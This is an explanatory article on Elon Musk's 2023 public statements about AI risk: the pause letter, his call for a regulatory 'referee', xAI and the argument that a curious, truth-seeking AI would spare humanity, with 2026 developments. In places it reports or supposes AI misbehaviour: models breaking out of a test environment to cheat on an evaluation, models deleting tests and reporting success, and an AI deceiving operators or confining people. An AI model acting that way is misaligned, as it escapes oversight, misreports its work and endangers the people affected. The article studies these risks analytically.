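# Elon Musk's public statements on AI risk in 2023

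## Musk's place in the AI debate and what he said in 2023

Elon Musk heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and since 2022 he has owned the social network Twitter, which he renamed X in July 2023. He has warned publicly about artificial intelligence since 2014, and he helped found and fund OpenAI, the laboratory behind the chatbot ChatGPT. During 2023 he said that AI could destroy civilization, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems, asked politicians in Washington and London for oversight, and started his own AI company, xAI. The order of these events affects how to interpret them, and the press reported some of them weeks after they happened.

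### Musk and AI before 2023

Musk invested in AI before he became known for fearing it. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, lists him as an early investor in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The title quotes a speech Musk gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon he summons, and added that it never works out for him.

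In 2017 Musk told US state governors that AI puts civilization as a whole at risk, while car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harm only some individuals. He wanted AI regulated for that reason. On Twitter that summer he said AI was a far greater risk than North Korea, and in September he said competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

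In December 2015, Musk, Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that Musk and Altman would co-chair. Musk has said he wanted a counterweight to Google, whose co-founder Larry Page he thought was careless about safety. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) identifies Musk as the laboratory's biggest initial donor. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026), a report from the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, says he gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

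He left the board in February 2018, and accounts of why differ. At the time, Musk cited conflicts of interest with his work at Tesla, according to *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023). OpenAI (2024) describes a fight over control. By its account, the founders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and by the summer they and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. Musk then asked for a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive, which the others refused in September. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, and a month later he resigned as co-chair.

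OpenAI published this timeline and the emails while Musk was suing it, so it had an incentive to choose documents that helped its case. But Musk confirmed the central point under oath in 2026, testifying that he did at first seek a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. He said new shareholders would have diluted his holding over time. The jury ruled against him in May 2026, Fortune reported.

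OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and later took billions of dollars from Microsoft. Musk criticized this in a February 2023 tweet, which Pirate Wires reprinted. He wrote that he had meant OpenAI to be a nonprofit and open source (publishing its work for anyone to use), but that it had become a closed, "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Another tweet, of 17 February, read in full "What we need is TruthGPT", according to gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. Before he presented the company as xAI, Musk used the name TruthGPT for the rival AI he planned to build.

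### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March 2023. Researchers had worked with such systems for years, but ChatGPT let anyone type a request in ordinary language and get a fluent answer. Pastis describes ChatGPT's adoption as the fastest of any app up to that time. Meta's Threads grew faster in July, gaining more than 100 million users in under a week. Microsoft put a similar chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google released Bard.

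The range of these systems was as striking as their popularity. A single program could write computer code, draft a legal document and analyze data, which people had thought only trained professionals could do. Kahn describes the resulting fears that businesses would use the systems to replace staff and that the systems were a step toward machines more intelligent than people. When Musk repeated his old warning in the spring of 2023, his listeners connected it with these systems.

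Musk's own view of ChatGPT was mixed. In April he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that most humans cannot write as well as ChatGPT (Halon, 2023, *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*). But in July, according to a transcript on Readwise, he said that the most advanced AIs produced nonsense when he asked how to design a better rocket engine or battery. He added that ten megawatts of chips still could not write a better novel than a good human author, whose higher thinking runs on roughly ten watts. He was mostly alarmed about future AI, and told a Paris audience in June that there would soon be something "way smarter than the smartest human" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

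### Four terms

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. It can then answer questions or write code without separate training for each task. GPT-4 and the model behind Grok, xAI's chatbot, are both examples. Up to 2023, developers had made these models more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more chips. This is the background to the pause letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", though Kahn points out that the letter never defines power.

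Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Musk proposed a stricter standard in July 2023, saying that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, since humans have solved many. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was then unproved.

Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the most capable people. Musk often says "digital superintelligence", which he defines in Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years* as an AI "smarter than any human, at anything". He distinguished this from an AI smarter than all humans combined, which he called a higher bar. His forecasts do not clearly separate superintelligence from AGI. On 12 July he said he would be surprised not to see superintelligence within five or six years,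 so by about 2029, and two days later he gave 2029 as a rough guess for AGI. Comparisons of his predictions should note which term he used but not rely too heavily on it.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, want. It is hard because developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and then have to find out what it has learned. In his July talks Musk spoke of "AI safety", a broader term that also covers misuse and accidents.

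### The year in order

Several of the events have more than one date. The Nevada filing that created X.AI Corp., the legal beginning of xAI, is dated 9 March, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, but it became public only on 14 April, as IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) shows. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, dates the letter 22 March, but Kahn's report of it, with Musk among the signatories, appeared on 29 March. Carlson interviewed Musk on 13 April, according to the photo caption in Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), and Fox broadcast the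 interview in two parts the following week.

Musk took part in two live audio events on Twitter Spaces in July, which later accounts can easily confuse. On Wednesday 12 July, the day he launched xAI, he talked with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* covers that conversation. On Friday 14 July, he introduced xAI's founding team and took questions from the public.

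*Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2023) confirms the date of the autumn Senate forum and Musk's presence, and *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (Axios, 2023) gives his remarks afterwards. The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second evening, Musk talked with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at Lancaster House in London. *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023) quotes from their conversation.

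The first version of Grok followed within days. Musk posted on Friday 3 November that xAI would release its first AI "tomorrow", and FOX 13 Seattle's *Elon Musk debuts 'Grok' AI bot to rival ChatGPT* (2023) confirms that it was released that Saturday. The date of his conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman comes from *Lex Fridman #400 (2023)* on Musk Wiki, an online collection of Musk's statements.

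| Date (2023) | Statement or act | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | Tweets that OpenAI has become a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's control | Pirate Wires |
| 17 February | Tweets "What we need is TruthGPT" | gHacks |
| 9 March | Registers X.AI Corp. in Nevada, with himself as sole director | Fox Business |
| 22 March (reported 29 March) | Signs the pause letter | Future of Life Institute; Kahn |
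| 17 and 18 April | Tells Tucker Carlson that AI could destroy civilization and that he will build TruthGPT | Halon |
| May | Tells CNBC that Microsoft may control OpenAI more than OpenAI's leaders realize | Pastis |
| 16 June | Says in Paris that he never expected anyone to agree to the pause | Mollman |
| 12 July | Launches xAI and says on Twitter Spaces that he would pause advanced AI if he could | NBC San Diego |
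| 14 July | Presents xAI's team and its aim, a "good AGI" that tries to understand the universe | Readwise |
| 13 September | Calls for a federal department of AI after the closed-door Senate forum | Axios |
| 1 and 2 November | Attends the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Henshall |
| 2 November | Tells Rishi Sunak that regulation "will be annoying" but that a referee is a good thing | Seal |
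| 4 November | Releases the first Grok, through xAI, to a select group of US users | FOX 13 Seattle |
| 9 November | Repeats his call for oversight and his complaint about OpenAI on Lex Fridman's podcast no. 400 | Musk Wiki |

At a Tesla event in March, Musk also said there would be no point in anyone working once AI could help build the company's cars, and he admitted that the subject stressed him out. In November he told Sunak that a time would come when "no job is needed". Sunak, who said he believed work gives people purpose, was visibly less keen on the prospect.

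Five ideas recur across the table. Musk held that AI could destroy civilization, and that even a low probability of this deserved attention. He said he would pause the most advanced work if he could. From July on he asked for a referee, meaning an independent body with some power to examine what the leading companies do. He argued that a truth-seeking AI, built mainly to understand the universe, would want to keep humanity around. He also presented xAI as a third option, competing with Google DeepMind on one side and OpenAI and Microsoft on the other.

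## How dangerous Musk said AI was, and what he asked governments to do

In the part of his interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox broadcast on 17 April 2023, Musk said AI was more dangerous than "mismanaged aircraft design or production maintenance or bad car production" because it could bring about "civilization destruction". Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’* (2023), a reprint of CNN's report, also quotes him as saying that the probability was "non-trivial", however small people might think it.

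He had drawn the same comparison for the state governors in 2017, and it helps explain why he wanted rules early. Regulators learned much of what they know about cars and aircraft from crashes, which left people alive to investigate them. But Musk told Carlson that it could be too late to regulate AI once the technology "may be in control".

On a more immediate problem, Musk said in the next evening's broadcast that people would very likely use AI as a tool in elections. If it was smart enough, he asked, "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?" Halon also reports his suggestion that the government might need a way to cut the power to server farms in an emergency, and "some kind of hardware off switch" if software commands stopped working. He admitted that he had no precise answer.

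The off switch came up again in November, when Musk talked with Rishi Sunak at Lancaster House. He worried that humanoid robots might one day "get a software update and they're not so friendly any more", according to The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*. He also said that AI would on balance be "a force for good", that it could become a great friend to its users, and that eventually nobody would need a job.

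### Probability, severity and timing

In July, Musk forecast that superintelligence would arrive in five or six years. In these interviews, he put no number on how likely a disaster was, how bad it would be or how soon it might come.

Musk described the probability of disaster with adjectives such as "low" and "non-trivial", which would both fit one in a thousand, and arguably one in ten. SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023) reports that after the Senate forum in September he told reporters the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", then added "I think the chance is low". His descriptions of severity varied between killing everyone and destroying civilization, which could leave many people alive. That difference matters a great deal to anyone comparing AI with nuclear war or a pandemic.

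Musk's warnings are logically consistent with the promise of abundance. He reconciled them himself in Paris in June, when he said that the most likely outcome was positive but "that's not every possible outcome", so people should try to make the bad ones less likely (full remark in Mollman). A small chance of losing everything can justify a real sacrifice. Suppose, for illustration, that civilization would otherwise last another thousand years, all equally valuable, and that a pause means losing half a year of AI's benefits. The pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of destruction by more than 0.05 percentage points. Musk could therefore argue for action without a precise probability, but he needed some reason to believe that a pause would lower the risk at all, and his critics disputed that it would.

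Musk's view on jobs is less clear. The pause letter he signed in March lists mass automation among the dangers: "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" In November he predicted that outcome to Sunak and presented it as close to a benefit, though he granted that people would struggle to find meaning in life, as Seal reports. He may never have shared the worry about jobs, since people can sign a letter without agreeing with every line, but in that case the letter is a poor guide to which dangers he had in mind.

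### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, not Musk, wrote the open letter after consulting AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, which Musk signed, said AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" while laboratories raced to build stronger ones that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. It warned of lost jobs, floods of propaganda and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people. It also said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", although Musk himself ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter. OpenAI had written that independent review before training new systems might become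 important "at some point", and the letter said that point was "now".

The signatories wanted every key developer to join the pause and outsiders to be able to verify it. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Work on existing models could continue. Meanwhile, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and policymakers would speed up work on new regulators, on tracking large concentrations of computing power, and on liability for harm caused by AI.

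By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, came first on the published list and Musk fourth, but the press put Musk first. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) had only Musk's name in its headline. Two months later, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) still identified the earlier letter as the one signed by Musk and Steve Wozniak. Musk's prominence drew attention to the letter but also made his motives part of the argument, and critics soon suggested that he wanted time to catch up with OpenAI.

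Two polls in April 2023 found that more US adults supported a pause in AI development than opposed it. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% were in favour and 13% against. The question mentioned the fears of more than 1,000 technology leaders and gave no opposing view. Later that month, the research organization Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults with a more neutral question, which noted that other technology leaders disagreed. In that poll, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, but 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects.

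Specialists were more divided, and many doubted that a pause could work. Kahn reported that Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, said on Twitter that only governments could enforce one, and that having them halt technologies they do not understand would be "awful innovation policy". Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, thought the research would just happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, meaning that everyone might gain if all stopped, but anyone who stopped alone would lose.

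The organizers answered some of these objections. They suggested defining a model's power by the total computation used to train it, which would give a pause a measurable threshold. They argued that six months was too short for China and other countries to catch up, and that laboratories might privately welcome a joint commitment because it would relieve the pressure to compete. If so, Pichai had described a reason for the letter more than an objection to it. But someone would have to enforce such an agreement, and the letter left this to governments that had no means of doing it. The institute also conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause short enough to keep foreign rivals from catching up would therefore be too short to achieve its purpose, unless it created the political will to continue.

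Other critics thought the letter named the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said it fed the hype about AI, and that the real harms came from concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information and natural environments. Her own paper on the risks of large language models is the first work the letter cites. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected harm from ordinary mistakes by models connected to the internet, and suspected that the letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain. The institute replied that it cared about present harms too and had supported laws against them. This answers the charge of indifference but not Narayanan's suspicion, because warning that a product may be too powerful also helps to advertise it.

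No leading laboratory paused. In Paris on 16 June, Musk said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. By then it was easy to claim low expectations. If he meant it, he signed the letter without expecting laboratories to comply, so his signature is evidence of what he believed but not that he had a plan. Pichai had said in March that the people behind the letter probably intended it as a conversation starter.

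Musk does not appear to have signed the year's other famous warning, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 30 May. According to the statement, reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) featured Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and this time the headlines focused on Altman. The statement does not call for anyone to stop anything, which helps explain why the heads of laboratories could sign it. Hinton's signature also shows that he shared the fear behind the pause, though he rejected the pause itself.

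### The referee

Musk kept asking for oversight after he stopped asking for a pause. He had already told Tucker Carlson that an agency should begin with a group that seeks insight into AI, then ask industry for its opinion, and only then propose rules.

Musk expanded on this at a closed Senate forum on 13 September, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had gathered almost two dozen executives, advocates and sceptics. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone raised a hand. They agreed much less on what the rules should be, according to Fortune (2023).

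Musk told the Washington Examiner (*Musk calls for AI regulations due to 'potential danger to the public'*) that people want some oversight of anything that might endanger them. He compared the industry to sport, which needs a referee. The Sun (Malaysia) (2023) paraphrases him as saying that a regulator would make sure companies act safely and in the public's interest. He did not want Congress "jumping in at the deep end and making rules". In Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*, he described the steps: a group studies the situation, someone proposes rules, industry objects, the parties reach a rough consensus, and the result becomes law. Asked whether Congress was ready to be the referee, he said "not yet".

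After Sunak described how Britain's new safety institute would test models before their release, Musk answered that he dealt with regulators all over the world, for rockets, cars and Starlink, his satellite internet service, and disagreed with less than 1% of their rules. He said people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with a regulator feared that one would slow them down and annoy them. "They're not wrong about that," he said, in the transcript on Dailymotion, but he still thought a referee was a good thing. This is some of his best evidence, because he had experienced those drawbacks himself, but it applies imperfectly to AI. Aviation regulators know what a safe aircraft looks like and can ground an unsafe one, but nobody in 2023 had an equivalent test for a language model.

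Musk also addressed Hinton's point about China, which had joined 27 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a warning that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. He told Sunak that the summit would have been pointless without China, since a country outside any safety commitments would "jump into the lead". Hours before the talk, he had posted a cartoon online in which governments voice concern about AI while secretly hoping to build it first. Henshall notes that the conversation with Sunak was still friendly.

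A week later, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Musk described a much weaker body that might have no enforcement power and could only voice its concerns publicly.

If such a referee publicly judged a new model dangerous, the laboratory might release it anyway. Under the scheme Musk described in September, the laboratory would eventually be breaking a law, but under the one he described to Fridman, it would face only bad publicity. Bad publicity can matter, because customers may leave, staff may resign, and legislators may finally act. But the pause letter had already drawn publicity, with thousands of signatures and majority support in the polls, and the laboratories carried on. A referee would have better evidence than the letter did, because its inspectors would have seen the model from the inside. Yet without legal powers they could get inside only by invitation, and a company that expected a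 bad report could withdraw it. The voluntary testing agreement that companies and governments announced at Bletchley had the same weakness. A body that only gathers and publishes information makes sense as the opening stage of Musk's September plan, but if it is the whole plan, it cannot stop a laboratory from releasing a dangerous model.

### Musk's position in 2026

By July 2026, when *The Economist* interviewed him, Musk had changed his mind about who should check AI models. He said leading companies should give one another a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government should step in, he said, only if a company flagged a security problem that it was not working to fix. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Musk's reason was that officials without deep technical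 knowledge would find it hard to judge whether a model was safe to release.

That objection has some force, but in 2023 Musk proposed to meet it by having the regulator study AI first. Having rivals review each other removes the independence that made the referee attractive. Rivals have the expertise, but they also have an interest in delaying each other, or in going easy on each other in return for the same treatment. In August 2023, 82% of voters in a YouGov survey said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. The plan also needs the other companies to take part, and by September 2026 they had turned it down, according to the German report *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026).

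Musk considered AI no less dangerous than before. The day after he recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Narayanan had expected harm to come through internet connections, and the letter had warned of models that their makers could not control. This incident had elements of both. Musk replied to a post that listed it among other recent advances, "We are in the Singularity." The word usually refers to the point when AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or control.

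On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Murphy (2026) explains in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Amodei feared self-improving AI systems could advance faster than companies' ability to control them. Amodei's essay proposed giving outside evaluators employee-level access inside laboratories, coordinating among companies in democratic countries and eventually reaching a global agreement that includes China. Altman endorsed the essay and promised to admit such evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right."

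Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complains that Musk gave up nothing by saying these three words. President Trump rejected the idea within days as a gift to China, and by 17 September, Grech writes, neither Musk nor Altman had defended it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead that the AI industry should not police itself, which applies equally to Musk's peer review.

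Musk has been less supportive of binding rules. At a meeting of G20 innovation ministers on 1 September, he wanted new technologies to be "default legal" and said that heavy regulation, especially in the European Union, slows innovation and protects established companies from startups. *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), the source for these remarks, is a video summary reposted on a forum, so the wording may not be exact. The remarks fit the July interview, in which he treated government as the last resort. In the G20 speech he also forecast more than a billion humanoid robots within a decade. Software updates to such robots had worried him in 2023. He has backed a slowdown since then, but he did not ask for a law requiring one in any of these statements.

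## The claim that a truth-seeking AI would spare humanity

In a broadcast on 17 April 2023, Musk told Tucker Carlson that he would start TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI" whose purpose would be to understand the universe, according to Fox News. He thought this might be the best path to safety, since such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". Bateman (2023) reports that he drew a parallel with chimpanzees, which humans could wipe out but choose not to.

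Musk also proposed TruthGPT in response to ChatGPT's politics. He told Carlson that political correctness was "simply another way of being untruthful", according to NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’*. He said that training AI to be deceptive was a path to "AI dystopia". Zahn (2023) put this to several researchers in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI answered, "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me'".

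By July Musk was talking more about curiosity. TechCentral reported that on Twitter Spaces on 12 July he said xAI would try to make a "maximally curious" AI instead of programming morality into it, and that this was his best idea for AI safety. Two days later, in a 90-minute chat that *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* (Dang and Hu, 2023) describes as often meandering, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He added that he loves Mars but that it is much less interesting than an Earth with humans on it.

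### Why he did not want to program morality

Musk gave two reasons against programming morality into an AI. Somebody would have to choose whose morality to program, and the programmed morality might flip into its opposite. CMSWire quotes him on this second problem, the "Waluigi problem", named after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's Super Mario games: "If you make Luigi, you risk creating Waluigi at the same time." In theory, a model that learns to be good also learns exactly what being bad would involve, so a small push could reverse it. Musk thought physics didn't have this problem, because there is no such thing as "not physics".

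Scott Alexander replied on 17 July 2023 in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He liked the spirit of the plan and shared Musk's unease about building one culture's values into AI. But he saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and in his experience it refused to do so. He added that the effect, if real, would also threaten Musk's design by producing an AI that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

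Musk's point about physics does not answer that objection, because an AI's attitude to facts can be inverted even though the facts cannot. An AI has to know the truth to lie well. Musk also does not avoid the question of whose morality an AI should follow, since someone at xAI still decides that understanding the universe should come before everything else.

### Four meanings of truth

Musk used the word "truth" for at least four properties of an AI, and only one of them supports his safety claim.

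In one sense, a truth-seeking AI is honest with its users, telling them what it believes. Musk's example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the crew to a mysterious monolith and also to keep them from learning about it, so it decided to kill them and deliver their bodies. In the Readwise transcript of 14 July, Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie.

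Musk also discussed factual accuracy, most fully with Lex Fridman in November. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he complained that language models hallucinate (state invented things as fact) most on difficult, important questions, where they tend to be "confidently wrong". He blamed their word-by-word prediction, in which small errors can add up until the text makes no sense. In July he had also blamed training on the internet, which teaches a model what is popular. A model trained when everybody believed that the Sun went round the Earth would have repeated that. His remedy was to check a model's conclusions against physics. A colleague proposed starting with mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, and moving on to fuzzier subjects later.

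Musk also used "truth-seeking" to mean free from political bias. He suggested that an AI answer questions of opinion conditionally, by saying what follows if you hold a given belief. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Zahn that Musk was right to see unreliable AI as a safety risk but that tying the problem to political correctness might be a mistake.

Finally, Musk meant an AI whose ultimate goal is to understand the universe. Such an AI would seek knowledge for its own sake and do other things only as far as they helped it do so. His safety claim depends on this meaning because it is about what a superintelligence would want, and a system can be accurate and fairly neutral without wanting to keep people alive.

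The goal of seeking truth could even make an AI less honest. If an AI's main goal were to finish an experiment that its operators would stop if they knew the risks, it would have a reason to deceive them. Human scientists have sometimes misled their subjects in order to learn something. Musk tended to speak as if an AI that valued truth would also be honest.

### The argument in steps

Musk never set the argument out formally. It needs four premises:

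1. Developers can give an AI the main aim of understanding the universe.
2. Such an AI would find a world with humans more interesting than one without them.
3. It would preserve what interests it.
4. It would preserve humans in a condition that is good for them.

All four have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. Humanity might survive for some other reason, so this is not a survival estimate, but it shows how quickly doubt builds up in this kind of argument. Musk has acknowledged uncertainty about the plan. When Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, he said that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying.

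### Giving an AI the aim

Alexander thought the plan would fail at the first step, giving the AI the intended aim. Developers shape a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, but many different aims can produce the rewarded behaviour. He imagined an AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. Its real aim might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this most easily by destroying the solar system, because it would then have no atoms left to track.

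Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, make the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. That is a problem for every alignment plan, including plans for kind or obedient AI, so it doesn't count against Musk's plan more than the others.

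Musk chose curiosity largely to avoid having to specify morality, but someone has to define curiosity too. The number of sand grains on a beach and the origin of life are both truths, though people care more about the second because of the kind of creatures they are. To be curious about the right things, an AI would need something close to human taste, which may be no easier to write into a training objective than human morality.

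An AI could also want truth as a means rather than for its own sake, as a driver wants an accurate map in order to get somewhere. Most practical training rewards wanting truth as a means, including the training Musk described to Patel, in which developers would test an AI's designs against the laws of physics. A rocket with a design error blows up, so the AI has to be right about rockets, but it could want the rocket for any purpose.

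Patel made a similar point using history. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new science, he said, but nobody would have wanted them to grow steadily more powerful because of it. Musk replied that people who are stuck in a system can do physics within it without believing in it. This may be a fair defence of the physicists, but it supports Patel's case, because if we can't infer scientists' loyalties from their good work, we can't infer an AI's aims from its skill at physics either.

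Musk had a better answer when Patel asked about models that cheat, for instance by deleting the test they were meant to pass and reporting success. He said xAI was working on "debuggers" that would trace a mistake or an attempt to deceive to its origin in the model's training, and he praised Anthropic's work in this area. Tools like these could in principle show whether a model had acquired the aim its developers intended, which would support the first premise. But they would be just as useful for checking whether a model was kind or obedient, so they are no reason to prefer curiosity.

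### Whether people are interesting enough

Musk usually compares humanity with rocks, which are clearly less interesting. It is harder to argue that humanity is more interesting than whatever a superintelligence could make out of the same matter. Alexander asked whether humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people would be, especially after the AI had studied humans for a thousand years. Patel asked why an AI would not find its own robots more interesting than humans.

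Musk gave his best defence of the plan in his reply to Patel. He said that a curious mind cares about the scope of intelligence, meaning its variety, as well as its scale. An AI that wiped out humanity, he argued, would gain slightly more identical robots or solar cells but lose all the information that humanity carries, including any chance of seeing how humans develop.

The arithmetic supports Musk's claim in the long run. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. It might have to give up much more early on, when Earth held all the factories and power stations it could reach.

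His point about information also answers part of Alexander's worry that the AI would get bored, since a changing civilization keeps producing things to learn. But the AI might be able to keep the information without the people. Alexander predicted that it would scan everyone, get rid of the originals and run simulations, mostly crude ones because those take fewer resources.

Musk takes a similar idea seriously, though he was partly joking when he described it to Patel. He said that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it probably shuts down boring simulations, as engineers do with theirs, so humanity should stay interesting. In this scenario, vastly superior beings are curious about us but would end our world once they lost interest.

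### What curiosity does for its objects

Suppose a biologist wants to know how diet affects ageing. She buys a hundred nearly identical mice, puts half on a restricted diet and keeps them all in identical cages so that nothing else can influence the result. She feeds them, treats infections that would spoil the data and records everything. When the experiment ends, she kills them to examine their organs.

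A scientist's interest in her lab mice explains why they exist, but also why they live in cages and die on a schedule. Any protection they have from worse treatment comes from her compassion, the law or an ethics committee, not from her curiosity. She might well breed more mice for the next study, so her research keeps mice as a kind in existence without sparing the individual animals. An AI that found humanity interesting could spare it in the same sense, by preserving the species while confining and killing individual people.

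Alexander put it more briefly, writing that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this rarely ends well for the flies. He added that an AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half suffering as a control group. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way of producing truths. Their argument is strongest if the AI values the total amount of truth it discovers. If it values variety, as Musk hopes, it is more likely to include humans in its plans, but they still might not be happy or free.

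A defender of Musk could say that a truth-seeking AI would be less like the biologist than like a field naturalist, who tries not to disturb wild animals because captivity changes their behaviour. If humanity is interesting because of where it will go next, the AI would have a reason to leave people free. This is a good reply to the worry that it would keep humans in tanks, but a naturalist who will not interfere also lets animals starve. Musk promises that AI will bring abundance, yet an AI that observed people in this way would have no reason to cure diseases or end poverty, and it could learn as much from disasters as from prosperity.

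The chimpanzee comparison has a similar weakness. When Musk repeated it in 2026, he pointed out that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. Patel observed that humans are not helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk himself had used primates as a warning in 2018, when he told Axios that humans had pushed other primates into small habitats, cages and zoos, and called this "one possible outcome for us". People also protect chimpanzees partly out of sympathy, a motive that curiosity alone would not give an AI.

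Patel asked whether a reserve was the best humans could hope for. Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would certainly emphasize this to it. In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (The Economist, July 2026), he said that people should try to make sure AI "cares about humanity" and wants us to be happy, then repeated that a truth-seeking and curious AI would foster humanity. Telling an AI to care about people is sensible and would make the fourth premise much stronger, but it is also a way of programming morality, which the curiosity plan was meant to make unnecessary.

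### Whether people could correct a mistake

Alexander recommended building AI that follows orders. If Musk had such an AI, he could order it to be maximally curious, and if it began dissecting people he could order it to stop. An AI that was curious from the start would have no reason to obey him. Obedient AI is also useful in offices today, so developers can practice building it before failures become more dangerous.

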